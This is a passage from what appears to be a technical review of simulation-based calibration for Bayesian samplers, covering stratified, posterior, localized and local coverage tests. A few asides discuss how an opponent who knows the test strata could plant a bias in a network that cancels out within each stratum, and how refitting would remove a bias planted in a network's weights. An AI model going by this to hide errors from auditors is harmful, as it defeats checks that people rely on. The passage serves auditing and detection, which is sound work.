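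### Testing near the observed data in approximate Bayesian computation

Statisticians had a practical reason to stratify before SBC was named. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) simulates many pairs of parameters and data from the model and keeps the parameters whose data lie within a chosen distance, the tolerance, of the observed data. With an unlimited tolerance, ABC keeps every parameter value and returns the prior, so a test that accepts the prior is useless for choosing the tolerance.

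Prangle, Blum and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic tools for approximate Bayesian computation using the coverage property*, proved that the exact posterior passes the test however datasets are selected, as long as the selection depends only on the data. They also proved that the prior passes whenever the tested parameter values θ̃ follow the prior. If the test is restricted to datasets near the observed one, the exact posterior still passes, but the prior is usually no longer guaranteed to. In their procedure, the analyst takes the 200 simulations whose data are closest to the observed data, treats each in turn as the observed dataset, and runs ABC on it using the other simulations.

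They tried this on 100 data points from a skewed distribution, with two million simulations in total. When they picked the 200 test datasets at random from all the simulations, the test accepted very large tolerances, at which ABC returned the prior. With the 200 datasets nearest the observed data, it rejected these and supported tolerances of up to about 0.28. The random selection also showed faults at small tolerances that did not appear with the nearest datasets. Xing, Nicholls and Lee (2020) point out in *Distortion estimates for approximate Bayesian inference* that an average over all datasets can lead an analyst to discard an approximation that works well on the data at hand, or to accept one that works badly there.

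Using more test datasets gives the test more power, but they come from a wider region, where the prior is more likely to pass. In this example, 100, 200 and 500 datasets led to similar conclusions.

Prangle and colleagues also re-examined a published study of human population history that compared three models with nine parameters each. Plain ABC failed the check for nearly every parameter at every tolerance. Most of the problems disappeared after a regression adjustment, which corrects the kept parameter values for the remaining distance between simulated and observed data. The original study had used this adjustment, so the check largely supported its results.

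Modrák and colleagues consider splitting impractical in most cases, because each part has fewer simulations and the tester must correct for multiple tests. They make an exception when only one region of the data matters. For example, an analyst may know the plausible variance of an outcome across a population but have no easy way to express this as a prior on regression coefficients. The analyst can then simulate from a loose prior and keep only datasets with a plausible variance.

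### What stratifying costs

The strength of the objection depends on whether sampler runs or simulations are the bottleneck. Suppose the failing set B has mass ε and lies inside a stratum of mass π. B then makes up a fraction ε/π of the stratum, so about 3π/ε sampler runs on datasets from the stratum give a 95% chance of including at least one dataset in B. But only a fraction π of simulations land in the stratum, so collecting that many datasets by rejection still takes about 3/ε simulations, as many as the pooled test needs.

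The table gives the costs for ε = 10⁻⁴ and π = 1%. The last two rows are for a half-size failure.

| Cost | Pooled test | Test within the stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler runs for a 95% chance of one hit | 30,000 | 300 |
| Simulations for the same chance | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Sampler runs to reach the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold | 740 million | 74,000 |
| Simulations to reach it | 740 million | 7.4 million |

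If MCMC takes one minute per dataset, 300 runs take five hours and 30,000 take three weeks, so reducing the number of runs can by itself make a test feasible. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also needs fewer simulations within the stratum, because correct ranks from outside it would only add noise.

These figures apply if the tester knows which stratum to examine. Otherwise, the tester has to test every stratum and correct for the extra chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level equally among K strata. The approximation 2exp(−2c²) for the false-alarm probability then gives a threshold of c/√n, where n is the number of datasets in each stratum and c = √(½ ln(40K)).

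| Strata K | Threshold | Runs per stratum, gap of 0.25 | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36/√n | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.73/√n | 48 | 480 |
| 100 | 2.04/√n | 66 | 6,600 |
| 1,000 | 2.30/√n | 85 | 85,000 |

With 100 strata, each stratum needs about 2.25 times as many runs as a single test, so the whole test needs about 225 times as many. Nearly all of this increase comes from filling 100 groups instead of one, rather than from the correction.

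When an error affects all datasets alike, the stratified test needs 225 times as many runs as the pooled test because it has to detect the same gap in every stratum that the pooled test detects overall. If the error affects only one of 100 equal strata, the pooled gap is 0.0025, and the pooled test needs about 295,000 runs to reach its threshold, while the stratified test needs 6,600. A tester can run both tests on the same simulations.

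Amortized samplers make stratified tests more practical. In *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026) compared samplers for a model of decision-making with 500 participants per dataset. A fully amortized network produced about 3,850 draws per second. Their own method, which alternates between neural and MCMC updates, produced the equivalent of 32 independent draws per second. At those speeds, 100 draws for each of 6,600 datasets would take about three minutes with the network and nearly six hours with their method, not counting the simulations.

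The fast network in this comparison had a low calibration error, but Stevenson and colleagues attribute this mostly to its posteriors staying close to the prior, especially for variances. Splitting the datasets by how much the participants' responses varied could have exposed the problem. They recommend checking separate regions of the conditioning values and separate data summaries to find errors that cancel out when the datasets are pooled.

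They also use a two-parameter model to show how much a rare error can distort a larger algorithm's results. The neural update is wrong only when the other parameter equals 1. The model's numbers can be chosen so that this value has a posterior probability of 2%, but the sampler spends 98% of its time there because the wrong update makes it hard to leave. A stratum for that value would test the faulty update directly.

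### Who chooses the strata

The simplest strata use features the analyst chooses before looking at any ranks, such as the sample size, the average, the number of zeros or the largest observation. These features must be computable from the data. In Bonart's study of liquid films, for instance, the unfinished runs had the smallest true noise scales. An analyst who wants to examine low-noise datasets must select them by estimated noise, because selecting by the true value would make a correct sampler fail the test.

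Analysts can also build strata from the questions where a mistake would do the most harm. To test a guardrail like the one in the Scientist AI proposal, they could set a separate quota of questions for each kind of harm. If a blind spot affects one in 10,000 safety questions, a random sample needs about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance of including an affected one. If the blind spot lies entirely within a category that makes up 1% of safety questions, about 300 questions from that category are enough. Testers need questions with known answers, and these may be hard to find for harms that have never happened.

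Groups must be defined using the dataset alone, without the θ that generated it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and on two in the second. The forecasts were accurate, though the first city's mayor could complain that 80% was far too high for her sunny days. Nobody could have identified those days in advance. Selecting simulated pairs by θ is the same mistake as grouping days by whether it rained.

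If nobody knows where to look, a program can search for the worst group, but the final test then needs fresh data. With 100 independent groups and a correct sampler, at least one group will fail at the 5% level 99.4% of the time, so reporting the worst group's original p-value would almost always produce a false alarm.

*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2023) develops such a search for models that predict the probability of an event, such as a patient's death. The search has three steps.

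1. On one part of the data, train several models to predict the risk model's errors from the patients' features.
2. Sort the remaining patients by predicted error, and add up the actual errors from the largest prediction downwards. If a badly calibrated group exists and the search has found it, the total rises steeply and then levels off.
3. Compare the highest total with those from simulated outcomes that follow the risk model's own probabilities.

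The false-alarm rate is correct for any sample size, even if the models from the first step are poor. Trying more of them weakens the bound on power only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. Feng and colleagues advise using just enough data to train these models and keeping the rest for the test. The procedure had more than twice the power of existing methods on a mortality model.

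The same design suits SBC. The tester can fit a regression model to one batch of simulations to learn how the ranks vary with the data, use the model to pick out a group of datasets, and then test that group in a second batch. The comparison is even simpler than in medicine, because a correct sampler's ranks are uniform whatever the data. Since only one group is tested, the threshold returns to 1.36/√n.

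Small groups remain a problem. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses decision trees to find groups of patients for whom a clinical model is miscalibrated, and compares each group's estimated error with a new estimate from independent data. It warns that estimates for very small groups can be unstable and recommends repeating the analysis without those groups. A clinical researcher may be unable to get data from more patients, whereas someone testing a sampler can simulate more. The first batch must still include a dataset from the failing set, which takes on the order of 3/ε simulations.

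### Multicalibration: many overlapping groups at once

Strata can overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires a predictor of probabilities to be calibrated on every group in a large family of overlapping groups. A predictor is calibrated on a group if the event happens for about 30% of the members who receive a prediction of 30%, and likewise for every other predicted value. The family might contain every group that a small decision tree can pick out, or every combination of four attributes. It can't contain all possible groups, because calibration on all of them would require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample.

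When groups overlap, a large family of them can be checked with relatively few datasets. Suppose each dataset has 100 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. Fixing the values of any four features defines about 63 million groups, each containing a sixteenth of the datasets. The Bonferroni threshold rises only to 3.29/√n, so detecting a gap of 0.25 takes about 170 datasets per group. Because every dataset belongs to 3.9 million groups, about 2,800 datasets are enough for the whole family, fewer than the 6,600 needed for 100 separate strata. The total needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the share of datasets in each group.

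Computation can still be an obstacle when there are too many groups to list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than chance when no available rule is perfect. For some families of groups, no efficient method is known.

Training a predictor to be multicalibrated also takes more data than checking a finished one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that an error of at most δ requires about δ⁻³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the number of groups can grow as δ shrinks. Ordinary calibration requires about δ⁻². For δ = 0.01, that is roughly a million samples compared with 10,000. Ordinary calibration needs fewer samples because a predictor can achieve it by always giving the overall average, much as a sampler can pass SBC for θ by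 always returning the prior. The δ⁻³ rate also holds for quantile predictions, under a condition on the outcome density.

A posterior consists of more than one number, which increases the number of samples needed. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, study predictors of several linked properties, such as a mean, a variance that depends on the mean, and a skewness that depends on both. With k properties, the number of samples needed rises to about δ⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾, or δ⁻⁵ for these three.

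Lu and colleagues also show that some calibration goals conflict. Suppose the outcome is always 1 in one group and always 2 in another of equal size. The correct variance is 0 in each group but 1/4 in the two combined, so a predictor that gives only a variance can't be calibrated on each group and on the combination. Ranks avoid this problem because a correct sampler's ranks are uniform at every dataset and therefore in every group.

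These guarantees are weak for rare groups. The error in both 2026 papers weights each group by its probability, so a group that makes up 0.1% of cases can contribute at most 0.001, however bad its predictions are. An overall error of 0.01 therefore allows complete failure on any group smaller than 1%. The original definition excludes small groups from the family.

### Biases that fall between strata

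In principle, splitting the datasets into groups can expose any error in the distribution of a test quantity, because the error cannot cancel out within every possible subset of datasets. But a real test checks only some subsets, and an error can cancel out within each of them.

For example, suppose the Gaussian model has two measurements, y₁ and y₂, instead of one. The posterior depends only on their average, so it seems natural to split the datasets by that average. Now suppose a sampler makes the sign-dependent sampler's upward error when y₁ is larger than y₂ and its downward error when y₁ is smaller. The order of the measurements is independent of their average, so the two errors are equally common at every value of the average. The ranks are therefore exactly uniform in every stratum, however narrow. Splitting by which measurement is larger would reveal the fault with about 70 datasets,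 but a tester who knows that the order doesn't affect the posterior has little reason to try it. A neural network has to learn that the order is irrelevant, and may not learn it perfectly.

Errors that depend on combinations of features are even harder to detect. Suppose the error is upward when the average is positive and y₁ is larger, or when the average is negative and y₂ is larger, and downward otherwise. The errors then cancel if the tester splits by either feature alone, and can be detected only by splitting by both, into four groups. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million combinations of all 20, and the average combination contains one dataset in a million. Tests that split by at most four features would miss any error that cancels unless the tester splits by five.

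An opponent who knows the strata can exploit these gaps, so a tester who suspects a planted bias should choose the strata only after the sampler is final. This helps against errors that cancel within known strata, but not against an error on a tiny set of datasets, which is diluted in any stratum much larger than that set.

Shrinking a stratum around one important observation quickly increases the number of simulations needed. In the original Gaussian model, about 0.35% of simulated measurements fall within 0.01 of 1.4, so collecting 1,000 of them takes about 290,000 simulations. With ten measurements per dataset, practically no simulation matches all ten that closely. The tester can match a summary such as the average instead, but the test may then miss errors that depend on information the summary leaves out.

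## Tests centred on the observed data: posterior and localized SBC

An analyst who already has the real data, y_obs, can start from parameter values that fit those data instead of filling a narrow stratum with simulations from the prior. Posterior SBC does this by replacing the prior in SBC with the posterior given y_obs. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in a preprint, *Posterior SBC*, and extended it in the journal version (2026).

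### How posterior SBC works

The analyst runs the sampler once on the real data and then N more times on enlarged datasets.

1. Run the sampler on y_obs and take N independent draws. Each draw serves as one θ′.
2. For each θ′, simulate a new dataset y from the likelihood, usually the same size as y_obs.
3. Run the sampler on y_obs and y together, and take L draws.
4. Rank θ′ among the L draws, and test the N ranks as in ordinary SBC.

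In the Gaussian model with y_obs = 1.4, the exact posterior is N(0.7, 1/2). Suppose one draw from it is θ′ = 1.1 and the new measurement is y = 0.7. The exact posterior given both measurements is N((1.4 + y)/3, 1/3), or N(0.7, 1/3) here. About 76% of it lies below 1.1, so the rank of θ′ among 99 draws would be around 75.

The ranks are uniform for the same reason as in ordinary SBC. Once y_obs is fixed, its posterior is a legitimate prior for any further data. The new data depend on y_obs only through θ′, so Bayes' theorem gives

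p(θ′ | y_obs) p(y | θ′) = p(y | y_obs) p(θ′ | y_obs, y).

The left side describes how steps 1 and 2 produce θ′ and y when the sampler is exact. The right side shows that, given y, θ′ is an exact draw from the posterior for the enlarged dataset. The sampler's L draws in step 3 come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. As Säilynoja and colleagues note, this holds even if the model describes the real data badly.

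Step 3 must run the sampler on y_obs and y together. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens in the same Gaussian model if the analyst draws θ′ from the posterior but runs the sampler on y alone. For y_obs = 1.4, an exact sampler puts 72% of its ranks in the upper half and only 2% in the lowest tenth. The new data centre on 0.7, and the original prior pulls the new posterior means halfway back towards zero, so θ′ tends to lie above them. The mistake is to draw θ from one prior and test against another. Using these ranks to correct the sampler would change the correct posterior mean of 0.7 to 1.05 and the correct standard deviation of 0.71 to 0.61.

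Posterior SBC avoids this mismatch, but Cai and colleagues point out that it does so by checking a different quantity. Its ranks are computed from posteriors for enlarged datasets, whereas the analyst wants to know about the posterior for y_obs.

### Three comparisons with ordinary SBC

Säilynoja and colleagues first studied a model with 50 groups of five observations each, where τ is the spread between group means and σ is the spread within groups. A program can sample the group means directly (the centred form) or sample standardised deviations and compute the means from them (the non-centred form). The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but each gives MCMC a narrow funnel to explore on some datasets.

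They ran 500 rounds of ordinary SBC on each form and found no fault in μ₀ (the overall mean), τ, σ or the joint likelihood. They then ran 500 rounds of posterior SBC on each of two simulated datasets:

| Dataset | Centred form | Non-centred form |
|---|---|---|
| Groups differ widely, little noise (τ = 1.96, σ = 0.06) | passes | fails for μ₀ and τ |
| Groups nearly equal, much noise (τ = 0.06, σ = 1.96) | clearly fails for τ | possible slight error in τ |

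The values 0.06 and 1.96 are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the priors. Only 0.25% of prior draws are at least as extreme as the second dataset in both parameters, so 500 rounds of ordinary SBC would include about one such draw, and the other rounds would hide the error there. However, the standard MCMC diagnostics had already produced warnings in ordinary SBC, where 12% of the runs with the centred form contained at least one "divergent transition", a sign that the chain may have missed part of the posterior. Posterior SBC added information about which parameters the problem affected.

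The second comparison, which used a Lotka–Volterra model, had the opposite result. The model describes how predator and prey populations rise and fall together, and the data were counts of lynx and hare pelts from 1900 to 1920. Many parameter values drawn from the prior produced unrealistic populations and posteriors with two separate peaks. In 250 rounds of ordinary SBC, the ranks of the joint likelihood left the simultaneous band, although those of the individual parameters looked fine. In 500 rounds of posterior SBC on the pelt data, all the ranks stayed inside the band.

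More rounds make the band narrower, so the pass was not due to a weaker test. Posterior SBC was also faster, because it did not run the sampler on implausible data. Its 500 rounds took 2.5 hours (18 seconds each), while the 250 rounds of ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours (94 seconds each). An analyst interested only in the pelt data could reasonably have ignored the original warning.

The third comparison tested amortized samplers for two versions of the drift diffusion model that combine people's decisions with measurements of brain activity. For each version, the researchers trained a network on simulated datasets of 50 to 150 observations. Part of the network compressed each dataset to 32 numbers, and the rest turned those numbers and the sample size into posterior draws. Ordinary SBC gave satisfactory results for both networks, at the size of the real datasets and at twice that size.

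Posterior SBC on two real datasets gave a different result. The first network showed a minor problem on one dataset and none on the other. The second network failed badly on both for one parameter, the average time the brain takes to encode what the eye sees. New estimates of this parameter from data simulated from the network's posterior were also biased.

This is the most relevant case for targeted bias, because a network that looked sound on simulated data failed on real data. However, the network could be wrong on the enlarged datasets, on the real data alone, or on both. The enlarged datasets were half real and half simulated, and if the model fits the real half poorly, they may be unlike anything in training.

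### What a failure shows about the original posterior

The Gaussian model shows how loosely the ranks are tied to the error at y_obs. Suppose the sampler's draws are too high by b at y_obs and by b′ on the enlarged datasets. Measured in standard deviations of the enlarged posterior, θ′ is then too high relative to the L draws by

√3 (2b/3 − b′).

The table uses y_obs = 1.4. The last column gives the number of rounds at which the gap in the ranks reaches the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold.

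| Sampler | Error at y_obs | Ranks in upper half | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high by 0.5 at y_obs only | 0.5 | 72% | 36 |
| Too high by 0.5 at y_obs and on enlarged datasets | 0.5 | 39% | 140 |
| Exact, but with the prior N(1, 1) | 0.5 | 50% | never |
| Too high by 0.5 on enlarged datasets only | 0 | 19% | 17 |

The first three samplers make the same error on the real data, but their ranks are too high, too low and perfectly uniform, respectively. The last sampler is exact on the real data, yet it fails the test fastest. Posterior SBC can also be less sensitive than ordinary SBC. For a sampler that is too high by 0.5 on every dataset, ordinary SBC reaches the threshold after about 24 rounds and posterior SBC after 140.

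Säilynoja and colleagues write that posterior SBC can indicate the direction and size of a bias, but this requires assuming which run of the sampler is wrong. In the hierarchical study, they saw too few low ranks for τ and concluded that the centred form overestimates it. The same ranks would appear if the sampler were accurate for y_obs and underestimated τ on the enlarged datasets. Their reading is plausible because more data usually make the funnel easier to sample, but the ranks alone are not enough to confirm it.

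*Posterior Simulation-Based Calibration*, a guide to the Python package Simuk, demonstrates a failure that involves no error at y_obs. In its example, which uses the eight-schools model, the first run uses all eight original results, but the enlarged datasets deliberately keep only one of them alongside the new data. After 50 rounds the ranks are clearly skewed. If both runs had dropped the same seven results, the ranks would have been uniform, even though the sampler would have ignored most of the data.

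### A bias that passes perfectly

Suppose that on y_obs, and on every dataset that contains it, the sampler does exact inference under the wrong prior, r(θ). The sampler still passes posterior SBC, and the proof takes three lines.

1. The draw θ′ has the density r(θ′ | y_obs).
2. By Bayes' theorem, r(θ′ | y_obs) p(y | θ′) = r(y | y_obs) r(θ′ | y_obs, y).
3. Given y, θ′ and the sampler's L draws therefore all come from r(θ | y_obs, y), so every rank is equally likely.

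The result holds for any number of rounds and for every test quantity, including the joint likelihood. Almost any distribution q(θ) is the exact posterior at y_obs under some prior, namely one proportional to q(θ)/p(y_obs | θ). Posterior SBC therefore restricts how the sampler's output changes when new data arrive, but puts almost no restriction on what the sampler returns for y_obs by itself.

Such a fault can escape ordinary SBC as well. Suppose a sampler for the Gaussian model is exact unless the dataset contains a measurement within 0.01 of 1.4, in which case it uses the prior N(3, 1). For y_obs = 1.4 it returns N(2.2, 1/2), whose mean is too high by 1.5, or about two posterior standard deviations. Only 0.35% of simulated single measurements fall in this range, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in ordinary SBC needs about 300,000 datasets to reach its threshold. Posterior SBC never detects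 the fault, because every enlarged dataset includes y_obs and so the sampler uses the wrong prior each time. If it used the correct prior for the enlarged datasets, about ten rounds would usually be enough to detect the fault.

Säilynoja and colleagues recognised in 2025 that a bias could in principle stay consistent as data accumulate, but they considered this very unlikely in practice, and the 2026 version keeps the remark. The remark is convincing for the failures they had in mind, in which the code is correct but the algorithm has trouble exploring the posterior. If a chain misses part of a funnel, there is no reason to expect it to miss exactly the part that would make its results on y_obs and on the enlarged data agree.

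Outside that assumption, consistent biases are not especially unusual. A program with a mistyped prior has one, since posterior SBC never draws from the intended prior. Users on the Stan forum found a wrong exponent in the prior code for ordered proportions, and posterior SBC would have missed it. A network trained on simulations from the wrong prior would also pass if it had learned that task perfectly. So would a program that always drops the same original observations, because leaving out data has the same effect as changing the prior.

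Säilynoja and colleagues also expect posterior SBC to expose distortions caused by inaccurate numerical solutions of differential equations. Whether it does depends on how the analyst simulates the new data. If the same solver generates the data, and its error depends only on θ, the sampler does exact inference for a slightly wrong model in both runs and passes the check.

A bias can also be nearly consistent by accident. With plenty of data, doubling the dataset roughly halves the shift in the posterior caused by a changed prior. Many ordinary statistical biases shrink in the same way, including the bias of a maximum likelihood estimate, which is usually about inversely proportional to the sample size. Posterior SBC will hardly detect a sampler bias that shrinks this way.

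Posterior SBC remains useful, though Säilynoja and colleagues describe passing it as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the posterior. They also acknowledge that it can miss small problem regions and errors in opposite directions within the posterior, though this is less likely than missing them within the prior. For example, it misses a sampler that always returns the original prior, much as ordinary SBC does.

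### Enlarging the dataset

For MCMC, adding data usually means multiplying in another likelihood term. For an amortized sampler, the network must accept the larger input and be trained to handle it. The training range in the drift diffusion study covers both a dataset and its doubled version only if the original has between 50 and 75 observations. A network built for one image or one time series of fixed length can't accept two.

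The analyst also has to decide what kind of data to add. In a study of elections, it makes sense to add voters within the existing states, since the number of states will not grow. In a clinical study, adding new patients may be more natural than adding measurements of the original ones. But new patients provide little information about the original patients' parameters, so the posteriors of those parameters barely change and the ranks test them only weakly.

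When doubling the data would take too much computation, Säilynoja and colleagues suggest using random subsets. The first run might use half the original observations, and the second might add an equal number of simulated ones, which brings the dataset back to its original size. This also helps with a network that has a maximum input size. But neither run uses the complete y_obs. If the sampler fails only when certain observations occur together, many of the subsets will not include all of them.

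### Localized SBC

Posterior SBC draws θ′ from the sampler's own posterior. If that posterior is too narrow, the test rarely visits parameter values that the sampler has wrongly ruled out. Picchini (2026), in *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods*, therefore widens the region. The method draws θ* from a distribution g_λ centred on the approximate posterior, simulates y* from θ*, and ranks θ* against the posterior for which g_λ is the prior:

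p_λ(θ | y*) ∝ g_λ(θ) p(y* | θ).

Localized SBC is ordinary SBC with g_λ as the prior. In Picchini's version, the approximate posterior is a mixture of normal distributions, and g_λ is the same mixture with each standard deviation multiplied by λ. If g_λ is the posterior itself, the formula becomes p(θ | y_obs) p(y* | θ), which is proportional to the posterior given both datasets. Posterior SBC is therefore the case λ = 1. In the implementation, the match is only approximate because the mixture is not the final posterior and the method replaces each dataset with a learned summary.

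A larger λ does not make the test stricter. Suppose the sampler fails only for parameter values near the centre. Widening a normal distribution over d parameters by a factor of λ divides its density at the centre by λᵈ. For three parameters and λ = 2, the test samples a small central region an eighth as often, so an error there is diluted eightfold and takes about 64 times as many rounds to detect. Opposite errors in the wider region can also cancel. Picchini therefore warns that a pass at a larger λ does not make up for a failure at λ = 1.

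Picchini first tried the method on a simple epidemic model with two parameters, the infection and recovery rates. A benchmark collection supplied ten datasets with accurate reference posteriors. Each test used 2,000 simulated datasets. Picchini's summary counts eight passes at λ = 1, but the detailed results list nine:

| λ | 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets that pass, out of 10 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

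The only dataset that failed at λ = 1 was also the only one for which Picchini found the reported posterior unsatisfactory when compared with the reference. This agreement is encouraging, but one bad posterior in ten is a small test. The link is much weaker for wider designs, where two datasets with accurate posteriors failed as soon as λ reached 1.05.

Another dataset passed at λ = 1 and λ = 1.25 but failed at the two values between them. Either real errors or chance can produce this pattern. Six values of λ and two parameters make 12 tests. If these were independent, a perfectly calibrated method would fail at least one 46% of the time at the 5% level.

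For a three-parameter stochastic Lotka–Volterra model, the reported posterior was in the right region, and its predictions were almost identical to those from a long, exact MCMC run. But it failed localized SBC for one parameter at λ = 1 and for a second at λ = 1.05. In a study of real data on *E. coli* bloodstream infections, the method passed localized SBC at every λ tested except λ = 2.

### Auditing the original network

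The test that gave the puzzling Lotka–Volterra result examined a different fit from the one behind the reported posterior. For each λ, Picchini fits a new mixture and a new classifier to 2,000 simulations from g_λ, then tests them on 2,000 others. The original fit used 50,000 simulations, including 10,000 in its last round, so the failure may reflect the new fit's smaller training set. A pass shows that this type of method can work near the observed data, but the original fit could still have a fault there.

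Localized SBC refits for a practical reason. It needs only one fit of Picchini's method per λ, whereas posterior SBC would need a new one for every enlarged dataset. But refitting changes what the result means. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) draws the same distinction for coverage tests, which measure the quality of the training procedure if the analyst retrains for each observation, and diagnose the estimator itself if it is amortized. A refit would remove a bias that someone planted in a network's weights or one that arose by chance in a single training run.

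An auditor can adapt localized SBC to test a fixed network without retraining it or giving it an enlarged dataset. The network's output q(θ | y*) is supposed to be the posterior under the original prior p(θ). If the output is exact, weighting each draw by g_λ(θ)/p(θ) gives the posterior under g_λ. The scaled rank of θ* is then the share of the total weight on draws below it. For the Gaussian model with y_obs = 1.4 and λ = 1, the weighting converts N(y*/2, 1/2) into N((1.4 + y*)/3, 1/3), the correct posterior given both measurements.

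The weights make some draws count much more than others. When the datasets are informative and the posteriors are close to normal, each parameter typically multiplies the effective number of draws by about 0.6. With ten parameters, 10,000 draws would be equivalent to fewer than 100 equally weighted draws, which is still enough for a rough rank.

Posterior SBC can make rare failures much easier to find. The sampler that returns nonsense for measurements above 3.29 fails on 1% of datasets simulated from the prior. If y_obs = 3.4 and the auditor draws θ* from the exact posterior instead, about 10% of the simulated measurements exceed 3.29. If the failure shifts the cumulative distribution of ranks by 0.5 on those datasets, the overall shift reaches the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold at about 740 datasets, compared with 74,000 when θ* is drawn from the prior.

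However, g_λ concentrates only the parameters. With many measurements per dataset, data simulated from well-fitting parameters share broad features with y_obs but almost never reproduce its particular pattern of noise, so the simulations will rarely reveal a network failure caused by that pattern. Localized SBC also never runs the network on y_obs as part of the ranking. Posterior SBC includes y_obs in every run, but it can't distinguish a correct answer for y_obs from a consistently wrong one.

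### Use in amortized workflows

*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) places ordinary SBC before the analyst observes the real data and posterior SBC after. Software for amortized inference still relies mainly on ordinary SBC. *BayesFlow 2* describes checking a trained network for calibration and for recovery, which means comparing its estimates with the true parameters. Both checks pool many simulated datasets.

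Analysts can also use local checks during training, and Stevenson and colleagues suggest adding simulations in the regions where these checks find problems. They describe a "sweep check" that takes less computation. It starts the algorithm at the true parameters of many simulated datasets and applies one or more rounds of updates. Exact updates leave the joint distribution of parameters and data unchanged, so a systematic change in an average, spread or correlation indicates an error.

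*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for analysing thousands of real datasets with one network. The network must first pass ordinary SBC and a recovery check. For each real dataset, the procedure then measures how far the network's summary of the data lies from the average of the training summaries, allowing for their spread and correlations. If this distance is among the largest 5% seen in training, the procedure tries importance sampling and, if that fails, MCMC. Otherwise it accepts the network's draws.

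Posterior SBC is optional in this procedure because, according to Li and colleagues, it provides only necessary conditions for accuracy, needs new simulations for every dataset, and requires the network to train on inputs twice as large. Säilynoja and colleagues call the extra computation negligible for an amortized sampler, which is fair for one or two datasets, but the computation grows with the number of datasets. Li and colleagues' largest application had 15,000 datasets, and their network took about a minute to draw 2,000 samples for each. At that speed, 500 rounds of posterior SBC would take about eight hours per dataset, not counting the simulations, whereas their entire workflow took 11 hours. Testing all 15,000 datasets at the 5% level would also produce about 750 false alarms even if the network were exact.

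Across four applications, the distance test accepted the network's draws for 30,753 of 34,526 datasets, or 89%. Li and colleagues compared samples of up to 100 accepted datasets per application with accurate MCMC results, and most of the network's posteriors were good approximations. But they caution that a small distance does not imply a good posterior. The test uses only the data, so if the network is wrong on a dataset that looks ordinary, the procedure accepts its draws without further checks.

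## Local tests that estimate the error at one observation

A local test estimates the sampler's error at one chosen observation, y₀, from simulations near it. The tester simulates many pairs of parameters and data, runs the sampler on every dataset, and fits a model of how the sampler's error varies with the data. The tester can then use this model to estimate the error at y₀ or any other observation. The test doesn't need the enlarged datasets of posterior SBC or the predefined groups of a stratified test.

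Most of these methods estimate R(α | y), the distribution function of the scaled rank at dataset y. If the sampler is correct at y, then R(α | y) = α at every level α. With continuous data, no simulated dataset equals the observation y₀, and each one gives only one rank, so the tester has to use ranks from datasets similar to y₀.

A local test easily detects the error in the sign-dependent sampler, which passes pooled SBC perfectly. Out of 2,000 simulated measurements, the 100 nearest to 1.4 lie within about 0.15 of it. About 75 of their ranks fall in the lower half of the range, compared with 50, give or take 5, for a correct sampler. The tester does not need to know that the error depends on the sign.

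### The local coverage test

Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, turned this idea into a formal test. For each level α on a grid G, the tester marks every simulated pair with 1 if its scaled rank is below α and 0 otherwise, then regresses these marks on the data. The fitted value at y₀ is an estimate R̂(α | y₀). The test statistic is the average squared departure from the correct value:

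T(y₀) = (1/|G|) Σ (R̂(α | y₀) − α)², summed over the levels α in G.

Any regression method can be used, from a local average to a neural network. To get a p-value, the tester keeps the simulated datasets but replaces all the ranks with random numbers uniform between 0 and 1, refits the regressions, and recomputes T(y₀), repeating this many times. The p-value is the fraction of repetitions in which T(y₀) exceeds its original value. With 20 levels and 500 repetitions, this takes 10,000 regressions, but the sampler does not have to run again.

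The random ranks represent a sampler that is correct at every observation, although the hypothesis being tested is only that it is correct at y₀. If the sampler is correct at y₀ but wrong nearby, the nearby error can affect the regression's estimate at y₀, and the test may reject. A rejection is therefore evidence of an error at or near y₀, and how near depends on how much the regression smooths.

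In one experiment, a response depended on two correlated inputs, but the fitted model used only one. Its pooled ranks looked uniform on 200 test points. A global version of the test, which averages T over the test points, rejected this model (p = 0.004) but did not reject a model that used both inputs (p = 0.894). The local p-values showed where the first model was wrong. They were high along the line where the missing input equaled its predicted value and fell with distance from that line.

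In another experiment, which is closer to targeted bias, a network inferred the rotation angle of simulated galaxies from 400-pixel images. Of these galaxies, 90% were nearly round and the rest were very elongated. Zhao and colleagues chose the network with the lowest loss on held-out images, and the local tests showed that it fitted the round galaxies well but was severely biased for the elongated ones. The elongated galaxies still make up a far larger share of the data than the failing sets that pooled SBC misses.

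They recommend running the global test first and local tests only if it rejects. That order makes sense for improving a model in general, but not for checking one observation, because the global statistic dilutes a rare error just as pooled ranks do.

### Correcting the posterior at each observation

An estimate of R can also repair the sampler. If G(θ | y) is the sampler's distribution function and F(θ | y) the true one, then the definition of R gives

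F(θ | y) = R(G(θ | y) | y).

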